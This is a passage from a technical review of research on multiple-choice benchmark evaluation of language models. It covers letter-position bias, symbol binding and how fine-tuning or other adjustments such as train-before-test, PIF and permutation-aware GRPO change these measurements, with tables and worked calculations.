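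Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is compute, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing (25% on MMLU) and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Accuracy stays at chance until $\log C$ passes a threshold $c_e$, then rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of $\log C$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average accuracy lead of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

On MMLU, newer models led older ones by 7.3 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model for three epochs on the same 100,000 questions and fitted the regression again. The newer models now trailed by 0.5 points, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the training, and many that had scored at chance improved by at least 10 points.

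Real differences between models survived this much fine-tuning, rather than all models converging on the same score. Compute predicted accuracy even better afterwards, with $R^2$ rising from 0.943 to 0.989. The choice of learning rate doesn't explain the result. When the researchers gave only the newer models their best learning rate, those models moved from 0.5 points behind to 0.5 points ahead.

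They also recreated the gap using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each for one epoch and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points. After further training for both groups, the lead was 0.6 points. An older model fine-tuned this way therefore looks much like a newer model. A classifier given only compute and MMLU accuracy distinguished the two with 52.2% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

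The practice also lowers the compute at which a model first rises above chance on MMLU. Among older models, this threshold was about $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. After 64,000 practice questions, it was about $5.6\times10^{20}$, close to the scale of Pythia 410M. The threshold was still falling between 16,000 and 64,000 questions.

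### The gap depends on the lettered format

The newer models' advantage might come from knowing more of the facts that MMLU tests, or from having memorised its items, rather than from its format. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, normally use cloze scoring. To test whether format explains the advantage, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both in MMLU's lettered form and scored MMLU by the cloze method.

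| Test | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after fine-tuning all models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, letters | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | 0.1 | |
| ARC-Challenge, letters | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | |
| HellaSwag, letters | 11.4 | 0.9 |

*Size of the gap in percentage points, at equal compute.*

Newer models outscore older ones when answer options have letters, but the gap nearly disappears when the same questions are given cloze scoring, without letters. Greater knowledge should give newer models a lead under both formats. Memorised MMLU items would not explain why the gap also appears on ARC and HellaSwag when letters are added. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models are better at answering multiple-choice questions and do not necessarily know more.

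But "better at answering multiple-choice questions" could mean more than symbol binding. Letter scoring shows all the options together, so a model that had learned to choose the longest one would gain under it but might gain nothing under cloze scoring. The researchers never withheld the question, so their results can't distinguish symbol binding from a shortcut like this. The practice questions came from other benchmarks, which makes it less likely that cues specific to MMLU mattered much, but a cue like length could carry over between benchmarks.

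### Knowing the answer but not its letter

Gu and colleagues followed one base model, OLMo-7B-0424, through pretraining. For about the first 400 billion tokens, it scored at chance on lettered MMLU, although cloze scoring already showed that it had some of the knowledge. Of the 15 finished base models they tested, the weakest eight were near chance on lettered ARC-Challenge but above chance with cloze scoring.

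Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, tried to fix this with training. They fine-tuned ten checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a small open model, each on 32,000 questions with lettered options. Half the questions came from SciQ, a set of science questions with supporting passages, and half from SWAG, in which the model picks the most likely next event. They then tested the checkpoints on other benchmarks. The table shows results for the last checkpoint. Its final row is an artificial test in which the prompt states the colour of something and the model only has to find that colour among ten options.

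| Test | Chance | Letters, before | Cloze, before | Letters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25.0 | 24.7 | 46.1 | 57.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 20.9 | 33.9 | 49.0 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 24.6 | 39.8 | 51.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 25.0 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 37.6 |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 51.6 | 73.4 | 62.4 |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 53.7 |
| Copying a colour | 10.0 | 9.0 | 97.0 | 85.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

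The last row is the clearest case. Before fine-tuning, the model produced the right colour 97% of the time but gave the right letter only 9% of the time. With three worked examples in the prompt, it still gave the right letter only 12% of the time, and it scored near chance on the real benchmarks too.

Most of the gains in the table look small enough for the model to have had the knowledge already. On most of the benchmarks, the lettered score after training is higher than the cloze score before it, but Bunn and colleagues did not correct their cloze scores for answer length, and OpenBookQA's was below chance. Gu and colleagues used such corrections and five examples in the prompt, and measured higher cloze scores for OLMo-1B, such as 68.3% on ARC-Easy and 62.2% on CommonsenseQA. The comparison is rough because they may have used a later checkpoint.

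Cue use can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose that a base model, shown only the options, always leans towards the longest one, and that the longest option is right 40% of the time. Suppose also that it can name the letter of its choice on a tenth of the items and says A on the rest, where A is right a quarter of the time. Its choices-only accuracy is then

$$0.1\times 40\%+0.9\times 25\%=26.5\%.$$

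This is hardly distinguishable from chance. If the model learns from questions without cues to answer with a letter, its choices-only accuracy rises to 40%. A researcher who compared the two figures would conclude that fine-tuning had created a large bias, when the model already had that bias.

A base model that handles lettered options well on one benchmark may handle them poorly on another. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without examples, using both lettered options and cloze scoring. The models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze scoring on MMLU, but 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze scoring on HellaSwag. Since they can connect options with letters on MMLU, a lack of symbol binding can't fully explain their poor lettered scores on HellaSwag. Lee and colleagues think the cause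 is that choosing a continuation by letter is far from what pretraining teaches. A base checkpoint therefore needs a separate check on each benchmark, and cloze scoring is an obvious one.

### Base models that have already practised

Newer models can take the lettered test, but this may be because their pretraining already included something like it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues selected only models that a popular leaderboard classed as "pretrained" and whose technical reports mentioned no fine-tuning. Even so, the developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo had included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers had rewritten some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining text partly by testing how different mixes affected benchmark scores.

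Two models from the Allen Institute for AI show how much this might matter. Gu and colleagues score each model on ten benchmarks, both by answer letters and by the cloze method, and keep the better result. For the original OLMo-7B, cloze was better on all ten. For its successor, OLMo-7B-0424 (also called OLMo 1.7), letters were better on six, and the MMLU score rose from 40.5% to 54.4%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count fewer training tokens for the successor (2.0 trillion against 2.5 trillion), so more text of the same kind can't explain the change. The instruction data is a plausible cause, though the developers may have changed other things.

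Developers can also make pretraining resemble a test without adding any questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to rank ordinary pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Developers train a fast classifier to recognise the best-matching tenth, then keep only the top 10% of tokens. A model pretrained on these tokens is a base model by the usual convention, because it has had no fine-tuning.

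This makes it harder to interpret a bias that exists before fine-tuning. In a recent base checkpoint, the bias may come from general text or from exam-like material in the pretraining data, and few outsiders can check which. If the bias grows during fine-tuning, that is still evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, but the growth may be smaller than in a model with no earlier training on multiple-choice questions. A finding of no growth is the least conclusive, because the base checkpoint may already have learned any bias that the benchmark would teach.

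Some base models were probably trained on little test-like material. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a collection of curated datasets that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think unlikely to contain much of it. But every Pythia model they tested scored no better than chance on lettered MMLU. After training on the 100,000 practice questions, Pythia followed much the same trend with compute as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. So the cleanest baseline can't handle the lettered test without training. A researcher might instead use an intermediate checkpoint of a model with published data, picking one that already handles letters and was trained on little or no exam-like text, though it isn't obvious that such a checkpoint exists.

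### Whether the adjustment adds habits of its own

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same fine-tuning before testing it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended this approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning all models identically for each benchmark. Model rankings then agreed much better across benchmarks, and they recommend making the procedure a default part of testing.

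This remedy seems sensible for deciding which of two models is better. It is less suited to finding out whether fine-tuning causes answer-selection bias, because every model has had the training and there is no model without it to compare with. Equal accuracy afterwards doesn't mean the models are unbiased either, since the gap between newer and older models would also close if all 56 had learned the same preference for long options.

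There is one hint that the training did teach the models to prefer some option letters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points after the training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that most of the training questions had four options, so the models had mainly learned to answer A to D and not the later letters. When they randomly removed six wrong options from each question, the lead fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. However, they inferred the preference from accuracy and don't report how often the models chose each letter.

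Bunn and colleagues' results give this idea mixed support. Their model, also trained on four-option questions, copied colours perfectly with four options and scored 85% with ten. But the version trained only on SciQ, which also has four options, scored 99% with ten. The version trained only on SWAG scored 15% with ten options and 60% with two, where guessing gives 50%.

The SWAG version had reached 81.2% on SWAG's own test questions, but it evidently had not learned a general skill of finding an answer and naming its letter. Bunn and colleagues think SciQ transfers better to the copying test because both put helpful context before the question. Another possibility is that the SWAG version relied partly on cues in how SWAG's endings are written, which would not help it copy colours. This is a guess, because the researchers did not test it on the endings alone.

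They state that their method reduces a model's preference for particular labels because the correct letter varies across the training questions. This argument is reasonable. When each letter is correct equally often, training does not reward a preference for any one letter, and a model that had always answered A would lose accuracy by continuing to do so. But they report only accuracy, with no letter counts or recalls, so they did not test the claim. Balancing the correct letters also doesn't remove cues in the answer texts.

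The amount of training may matter here. In Bunn and colleagues' experiments, accuracy kept improving as they added SWAG examples, up to their largest set of about 50,000. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, try to teach the format with very little training. They freeze the model and train ten short vectors that accompany the prompt. According to an account of the method from Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, this takes about 80 steps on the benchmark's training split.

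If the format takes 80 steps to learn, a model trained on tens of thousands of examples could easily learn something else too. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because a small model like OLMo-1B may just be slow to learn symbol binding. Aleph Alpha also says that its method leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. That is plausible because the weights are frozen, but the ten trained vectors could still encode a preference for C, which isn't knowledge, if the training split favoured C.

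Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, use no training set. Their method uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. Training starts with a single question that has a known answer, then moves to the benchmark's own questions without the answer key. The model writes 32 responses to each benchmark question. The algorithm treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the responses that give it.

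They applied this to mathematics models. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B originally outscored their base model by 27 points on average, but this lead almost vanished after every model went through the procedure. The versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept an advantage. The fine-tuned models' original scores came from their developers' papers, so differences in prompting may have inflated the lead. For example, a base version of Llama 3.2 3B rose from a published 0.6% to 40.5% on the MATH500 benchmark, and it is very unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from its own majority votes.

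Rewarding a model for agreement among its responses can strengthen a bias. Suppose the model can't answer a question and picks A 40% of the time and each of the other three letters 20%. Among 32 responses, A will usually be the most common, so the algorithm rewards A, making the model more likely to pick it again. If the model eventually picks A every time, all its responses agree and it receives the full reward on every question.

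Something very similar happened when Wang and Heckel left out the single practice question on a benchmark of medical diagnosis. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%. It favored an answer text rather than a letter, but the result shows that an adjustment meant to remove a confound can create an extreme answer-selection bias. For MathQA, the one lettered benchmark in their main experiments, they rotated the options of the practice question to keep the model from settling on one letter. They don't report whether a milder letter preference remained.

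To check for overfitting, they ran the procedure on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, and the two accuracies were nearly equal for each model. This makes it unlikely that the models had merely memorised their majority answers, but it can't detect a general habit, which would raise or lower accuracy on both halves. MATH500 also has no lettered options.

All three experiments (on 56 base models, OLMo-1B and the mathematics models) measured accuracy, but none measured option preference or choices-only accuracy before and after the adjustment. Colour-copying questions might be a better first step for such a measurement, because they can teach a model to name letters and contain almost nothing else to learn. A researcher could train a base checkpoint on them, with the right answers spread evenly over the letters, and use the result as the baseline. This may not work, because transfer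 from SWAG to copying was poor, and a model that learns to name the letter of a colour may likewise fail to name the letter of a sentence.

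## Letter preferences after fine-tuning on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and bar exam questions

Two studies measured letter preferences in models trained on questions like those in the test. In one, Llama 2 had clear preferences after training on MMLU, while in the other its overuse of C shrank as it trained on bar exam questions. Neither study makes a clean before-and-after comparison, but their detailed results weaken some of the proposed explanations.

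### Llama 2 after training on MMLU

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, once on 99,842 training questions from MMLU and once on 8,971 from CommonsenseQA. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), whose small set of added parameters forms a correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$. Xue and colleagues set $r$ to 16 and the scaling constant $\alpha$ to 64. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a typical size in a 7B model, holds about 16.8 million numbers, and its correction holds about 131,000. That is still more than enough to change a letter preference, which takes only a small, constant shift towards one letter.

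They trained for three epochs with only the right letter as the target, then ran the answer-moving test. They also tried three other training targets. For the last one, they continued training from the weights of the model in the row above and penalized it for pairing a letter with a wrong answer text.

| Model and training target | Original test | All right answers at A | At B | At C | At D | Average shift |
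|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, letter | 54.6 | 65.7 | 45.6 | 58.4 | 47.8 | 7.7 |
| 7B, letter and answer text | 53.8 | 48.9 | 47.7 | 58.3 | 57.2 | 4.7 |
| 7B, the same with extra weight on the letter | 54.4 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 59.3 | 3.0 |
| 7B, with penalties for wrong pairs | 55.0 | 49.5 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.4 | 2.7 |
| 13B, letter | 59.2 | 54.8 | 64.6 | 56.3 | 61.5 | 3.8 |
| 13B, letter and answer text | 58.6 | 50.2 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 68.7 | 5.6 |
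| 13B, the same with extra weight on the letter | 58.7 | 54.3 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 57.5 | 3.1 |
| 13B, with penalties for wrong pairs | 60.0 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 64.8 | 56.8 | 3.0 |

*Accuracy on MMLU in per cent; shifts in percentage points.*

When the target was the letter, the 7B model's accuracy shifted by 11.1, 9.0, 3.8 and 6.8 points, an average of 7.7. On CommonsenseQA, the average shift was 1.4 points for the 7B model (the paper reports 1.3) and 2.8 for the 13B model.

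Xue and colleagues did not run the same test on the base models in the main experiments or the appendices. Their results therefore show that the fine-tuned models had letter preferences, but not that fine-tuning caused them.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues measured an RStd on MMLU of 23.0 for the 7B base model and 7.5 for the 13B one, or 12.6 and 4.1 with five examples in the prompt. These figures can serve as a rough baseline for the fine-tuned models, where the closest equivalent is the standard deviation of the four accuracies in the answer-moving test, 8.1 for the 7B model and 3.9 for the 13B one. The prompts and the exact measures differ, but the comparison suggests that training on MMLU weakened the 7B model's letter preference. For the 13B model, the result depends on which baseline is used.

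### Why a preference remained

Xue and colleagues suspect that the shifts in letter preference come partly from the answer key of the training data. C is the correct answer to 26.9% of their MMLU training questions, and A to 22.2%. In CommonsenseQA, each of the five letters is correct between 19.4% and 20.4% of the time, and the shifts are smaller.

However, the models also get many more CommonsenseQA questions right, and the average shift shrinks as accuracy rises even if the preference stays the same. For a model that always gives the same letter when it doesn't know the answer, the average shift on a balanced test with $K$ options is

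$$\frac{2(1-\text{accuracy})}{K}.$$

The last column of the next table divides the measured shift by this value.

| Letter-trained model | Accuracy | Measured shift | Shift if it always gave one letter when stuck | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MMLU | 54.6% | 7.7 | 22.7 | 34% |
| 13B, MMLU | 59.2% | 3.8 | 20.4 | 18% |
| 7B, CommonsenseQA | 79.8% | 1.4 | 8.1 | 18% |
| 13B, CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 2.8 | 7.4 | 37% |

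On this scale, the models trained on the balanced answer key are no less biased than the others. The calculation is idealised, but the smaller shifts on CommonsenseQA are at best weak evidence that a balanced key helps.

The answer key also doesn't easily explain which letters the models prefer. The 7B model did best when every right answer was at A, the rarest letter in its training data. When Xue and colleagues changed only the training target, keeping the same questions and key, the 7B model's best letter changed from A to C and then to D, and the 13B model's changed from B to D and then to C. If the key determined which letter a model prefers, the preference should have stayed roughly the same. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since Xue and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across random seeds.

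Their main explanation is weak symbol binding. As evidence, they compare models trained on the letter alone with models trained on the letter and the text. In 11 of 12 comparisons, PPA, which they treat as a measure of symbol binding, and the average shift moved in opposite directions.

But a letter preference itself lowers PPA. Xue and colleagues derive the link for a single question in a simplified case. If the model answers the question correctly in the original order and in most others, its shift equals one minus its PPA. The two numbers would therefore move in opposite directions whatever caused the preference. The colour-copying test that Bunn and colleagues used would measure symbol binding more directly.

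Their remedy, Point-wise Intelligent Feedback (PIF), is meant to strengthen symbol binding. For each training question, it adds one wrong answer text paired with a random letter, and penalises the model if it gives this pair a probability above a set threshold. With PIF instead of training on letters alone, the average shift on MMLU fell from 7.7 to 2.7 points in the 7B model and from 3.8 to 3.0 in the 13B model.

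The penalties don't reliably reduce the letter preference. Most of the 7B model's improvement came earlier, from training on letter and text with extra weight on the letter, which brought its shift to 3.0. When Xue and colleagues applied PIF directly to the base model, the shift was 7.9, no better than with letters alone. When they applied it to the 13B model after letter-only training, the shift rose from 3.8 to 6.5.

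For the 7B model, Xue and colleagues matched PIF's shift of 2.7 with a much simpler method, adding randomly reordered versions of the training questions, though accuracy was 0.7 points lower. If they added one reordered copy of each question, A's share of the correct answers would have risen only from 22.2% to about 23.6%. Seeing the same answer text under different letters may therefore matter more than exactly balancing the correct letters, though the extra training could also have helped.

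In another experiment, they trained on every possible order of each question's answer options, using a small random part of the training set to limit the computation. This greatly reduced the letter preference, and they conclude that it came mainly from the training data. For MMLU, the design would mean about 4,200 questions in 24 orders each. This makes each letter correct equally often, but it also repeats every question 24 times and removes most of the distinct questions, so the experiment can't show which change reduced the preference.

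### Llama models and the bar exam

The bar exam study does include a test before training. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on up to 1,514 practice questions for the Multistate Bar Exam, the multiple-choice part of the exam that most American lawyers take. They used a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision. The models had to name the legal field, explain the answer and give a letter. They were tested on a separate set of 200 questions.

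Fernandes and colleagues subtracted each letter's frequency in the answer key from its frequency in the model's answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 chose C too often, and Llama 3 chose both C and D too often. These biases shrank with more training questions, and Llama 2 was nearly balanced after 75 to 125 questions per legal field. They conclude that the models lost their letter preferences as they learned the task.

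The before-and-after comparison has a serious problem because the letter frequencies come from different sets of replies. Before training, 42.7% of Llama 2's replies and 30.5% of Llama 3's contained no usable letter. Some replies repeated a sentence until they reached the length limit, so when the explanation came first, the model never got to its answer. After training on ten questions per field, these rates fell to 5.3% and 1.6%. The letter frequencies could therefore change even if the models answered exactly as before on the questions where they had already given a letter.

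The same problem affects accuracy, because Fernandes and colleagues count a reply without a letter as wrong. Llama 3's average accuracy rose from 35.8% to 52.5% after training on 20 questions per field, but among replies with a usable letter it rose only from about 51% to 53%. After Llama 2 was trained on all the questions, its accuracy among usable replies rose from about 32% to 39%.

The extra right answers are too few to explain why Llama 2 became nearly balanced. If its preference for C had stayed the same on the questions it could not answer, the excess of C would have shrunk by only about a tenth. Either the preference weakened, or counting the newly readable replies changed the balance.

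A fairer comparison would use only the prompt formats that the untrained models could follow. Llama 3's median failure rate was 6%, so its failures came mostly from a few formats. It averaged 56.9% in its best format before training and 55.7% in its best format after training on all the questions, so training seems to have helped mostly where it had struggled to follow the instructions. The paper does not give letter preferences by format.

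It is also doubtful that Llama 3 started as a base checkpoint. Fernandes and colleagues attribute its early lead to "the instruct fine-tuned model's superior ability to follow prompts", and the stop marker they name for it is the one Meta's chat versions use to end a turn. Llama 3's C and D preferences could therefore have come from chat training. Llama 2's starting version is less clear.

A model's letter frequencies can match the answer key while its answers still depend on the order of the options. Fernandes and colleagues note that the frequencies could match even if every answer were wrong. The models' letter counts became more even, but the study did not reorder the options, so it does not show that order stopped affecting their answers.

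### Training models to ignore the order

Some researchers try to remove these preferences. Wang (2024), in *Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions*, a master's thesis at MIT, fine-tuned models with LoRA to see how the training data affects positional bias. Both enlarging and balancing the training set raised accuracy on test questions, and models did best when the training data had the same distribution as the test data. But a gain in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a preference weakened, because a preference for C would raise a model's score on a test where C is right unusually often.

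*Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy-Young, 2025) presents the answer options to the model in parallel, so that none comes first. Base models handle this unfamiliar input poorly, but fine-tuning helps them adapt. Fine-tuning only on MMLU questions also improved accuracy and robustness to reordering on CommonsenseQA and ARC. Even where this works, the base model's original preference may still appear with ordinary prompts, so the paper also tests models on ordinary prompts with the options in every order.

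Guda and colleagues train models to be consistent without giving them the right answers. They show a model the same question with its options in different orders and measure how much the probability of each answer text varies. Their permutation bias metric, PBM, is the average variance:

$$\text{PBM}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Var}_{\pi}\left[P(o_i\mid q,\pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order of the $n$ options and $o_i$ is the text of an answer. During training they penalise a log-probability version of this variance. A model could avoid that penalty by giving every option the same probability, so they add a second penalty for spreading probability evenly. They train only a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, on three models of about 3 billion parameters and four benchmarks.

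On average, PBM fell by 58% and the fluctuation rate by 52%, so the models became more consistent across option orders. Average RStd fell by only about 8%, and average CKLD, which measures the gap between the models' letter frequencies and the answer key's, nearly doubled.

The same method gave very different results for Llama 3.2 3B on two benchmarks. On QASC, a science benchmark with eight options per question, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 95.1% and RStd fell from 20.2 to 1.3 points. The model evidently had much of the knowledge already, because averaging its original predictions over different orders of the options gave 83.7% accuracy. On TeleQnA, a telecommunications benchmark, PBM fell almost to zero, but accuracy dropped from 45.4% to 38.3% and RStd rose from 10.1 to 20.0 points.

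A model can have a low PBM and still strongly prefer one letter if its probabilities are nearly equal. If it always gives the first option 26%, the next two 25% each and the last 24%, its PBM is 0.00005, yet it picks the first option every time. Something similar may have happened on TeleQnA, where the model's PBM after training was 0.0002 but reversing the options still changed a third of its answers.

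Guda and colleagues also claim that an adapter trained on one benchmark generally works on others, but their tables are inconsistent on this for Llama 3.2. For the adapter trained on TeleQnA, the summary table gives an average accuracy gain of 28% on the other three benchmarks, while the detailed tables show lower accuracy on all three.

If the detailed tables are right, that adapter, trained to reduce order effects, apparently made the model choose the same option number almost every time on unfamiliar questions from QASC. Accuracy fell from 48.9% to 13.7%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, and reversing the options changed the model's choice on 99.5% of questions. RStd reached 32.9 points, close to the 33.1 that a model would score by always choosing the same option number. PBM still fell, from 0.0046 to 0.0012.

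### Rewarding consistent answers

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to be consistent. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. This can fail when the model's preference for a letter is very strong. Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question and picks A in all of them. If reward depends only on the answer, all eight get the same reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. Reordering the options doesn't help if the method treats each order as a separate prompt.

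Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, show each question with its answer options in five orders, collect eight responses to each order, and compare responses across orders. A model that always picks A is right in only one or two of the five orders, so its responses earn different rewards and it can learn from the difference. They also reward a response for choosing the most common answer text across all these responses and penalise it otherwise. They trained only on MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered inconsistently when the order changed.

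They tested the models on all 24 orders of each question's answer options and measured consistency the same way as PPA. Their main table compares an untrained model that answered directly with a trained model that reasoned step by step, which makes the effect of training look larger. A separate table allows a matched comparison for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Benchmark | Direct, before | Direct, after | Step by step, before | Step by step, after |
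|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 40.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 | 57.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.5 | 89.9 | 84.2 | 92.9 |
| TinyMMLU | 68.9 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 81.9 |

*Consistency in per cent. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and TinyMMLU is a small sample of MMLU.*

Consistency improved in every matched comparison, but on GPQA the gain is only 3.3 points when the model reasons step by step both before and after training, compared with 17.2 in the main table. Ordinary GRPO on the same reordered questions reached 55.6% on GPQA, 92.1% on ARC-Challenge and 77.9% on TinyMMLU, apparently also with step-by-step reasoning. If so, the new method's added features account for about half of the gain on GPQA and TinyMMLU and little of it on ARC-Challenge, and the rest comes from rewarding right answers to reordered questions.

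Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also retested PIF, Xue and colleagues' method. It barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's consistency on TinyMMLU (68.9% to 69.1%) but raised the larger Qwen3-32B's from 86.0% to 92.0%.

These results show that further training can make a model less sensitive to order, but they don't show what ordinary benchmark training does to a base checkpoint. "Base" here means the model before the paper's own training, which for Llama is the instruction-tuned version. Higher accuracy may also explain some of the gain in consistency. On TinyMMLU, for instance, step-by-step accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.9%.

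### How much the training data decides

Whether training adds or removes a preference probably depends mostly on how well an option's position predicts the right answer in the training data and how strong the model's preference already was. The best evidence for the effect of the data comes from related tasks in which researchers controlled the positions.

One such task is finding the answer to a question in a passage of text. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) examines models trained only on passages with the answer in the first sentence. The models learned to rely on the first few words, and BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 37.48%. Its score rose to 81.64% when training corrected for how often answers appeared in each position. Much of the failure therefore came from learning the position as a shortcut.

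*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compares placements more directly. It studies models that search for text relevant to a query, and varies whether the relevant evidence in their training texts is at the beginning, at the end or evenly throughout. On one test, even placement gave the lowest sensitivity to position in all eight models, 57–87% below the worst skewed placement. GPT-2-medium's sensitivity score was 0.592 when the evidence was always at the beginning and 0.080 with even placement.

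Neither task involves answer letters, but an uneven answer key should likewise reward a preference for its most common letter, while a balanced key penalises any preference. The size of that penalty depends on how strong the preference is. For a model that gives letter $i$ a probability $p_i$ on a four-option question it knows nothing about, the expected extra loss is

$$-\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\ln(4p_i).$$

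The extra loss is about 2.08 if the model gives A 97% and each other letter 1%, but only 0.05 if it gives A 40% and each other letter 20%. Training on a balanced key therefore strongly discourages an extreme preference but only weakly discourages a mild one, even though letter scoring gives the answer A in both cases. This could explain why Llama 2 7B still had a preference after training on MMLU, though probably a weaker one than before.

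Correct answers can be spread far less evenly across the letters in training data than in MMLU, especially when a language model writes the questions. In three sets of multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4o, the correct answer was B or C around 80% of the time, according to *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025). A model fine-tuned on such questions could learn to avoid A and D when unsure.

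*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) tests a simple fix, telling the question-writing model to distribute the right answers about evenly across positions. This worked well for larger models and those trained to reason, but less well for smaller ones. Reordering the answer options after the questions are written is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model following the instruction.

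There is good evidence that training on reordered questions can reduce order effects, although Guda and colleagues' results show that it can also go wrong. The effect of an uneven answer key on multiple-choice models is less certain, because none of these studies changed only the key and measured the base model first. A better test would be to train copies of one base checkpoint on the same questions, with each letter correct 25% of the time for some copies and C correct 40% of the time for others. Repeating this with several random seeds would show how much of the resulting preference comes from the key and how much from chance.

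## Word overlap in RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning on sentence pairs

One early study measured the base model before fine-tuning, but it used sentence pairs rather than lettered questions. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi et al., 2021) tested the language model RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning, and again after fine-tuning it on small samples of a benchmark's training data. Fine-tuning raised its scores on ordinary test items but lowered them on items built to expose reliance on a surface cue.

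A model that relies on word overlap predicts whether one sentence entails another from the words they share. It can correctly predict that "The cat chased the mouse in the garden" entails "The cat chased the mouse" just by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. But the same rule would wrongly predict that "The cat chased the mouse" entails "The mouse chased the cat".

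The three benchmarks are SNLI, which pairs premises with hypotheses; MNLI, which has the same task but more varied text; and Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

RoBERTa can attempt sentence-pair tasks before fine-tuning because it was pretrained to fill in hidden words. A typical prompt puts a gap between the sentences, as in "The cat chased the mouse? ___, the mouse chased the cat." The evaluator compares the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the gap, taking them to mean entailment, neither and contradiction respectively. The older method added an output layer with random starting values, so the model's answers before fine-tuning were meaningless. Prompting lets the evaluator run the same test on the same model before and after fine-tuning.

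Utama and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 to 512 examples per label, with five random samples at each size. Each benchmark had a matching challenge set, in which the two sentences in each pair share most or all of their words whether or not the answer is yes.

| Benchmark | Untuned | 512 examples per label | Challenge set | Untuned | 512 examples per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 |
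| QQP | 35.4 | 82.1 | PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 |

*Scores in per cent.*

On the hardest part of HANS, accuracy fell below 10% on sentence pairs where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. Utama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can destroy useful knowledge from pretraining.

### Whether the untuned model just answers "no"

The untuned model's better results might come from a tendency to answer "no". A model that answered "no" to everything would get every reversed sentence right without understanding any of them.

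On HANS, this can't be the whole explanation, because half of its pairs are entailments. Let $h$ be the share of entailed pairs to which the model answers yes, and $f$ the share of the other pairs to which it also answers yes. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{h+(1-f)}{2},\qquad h-f=2\times\text{accuracy}-1.$$

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The untuned RoBERTa scored 62.6%, and it answered yes 25.2 percentage points more often when yes was right than when no was right. After fine-tuning, that difference fell to 9.6 points.

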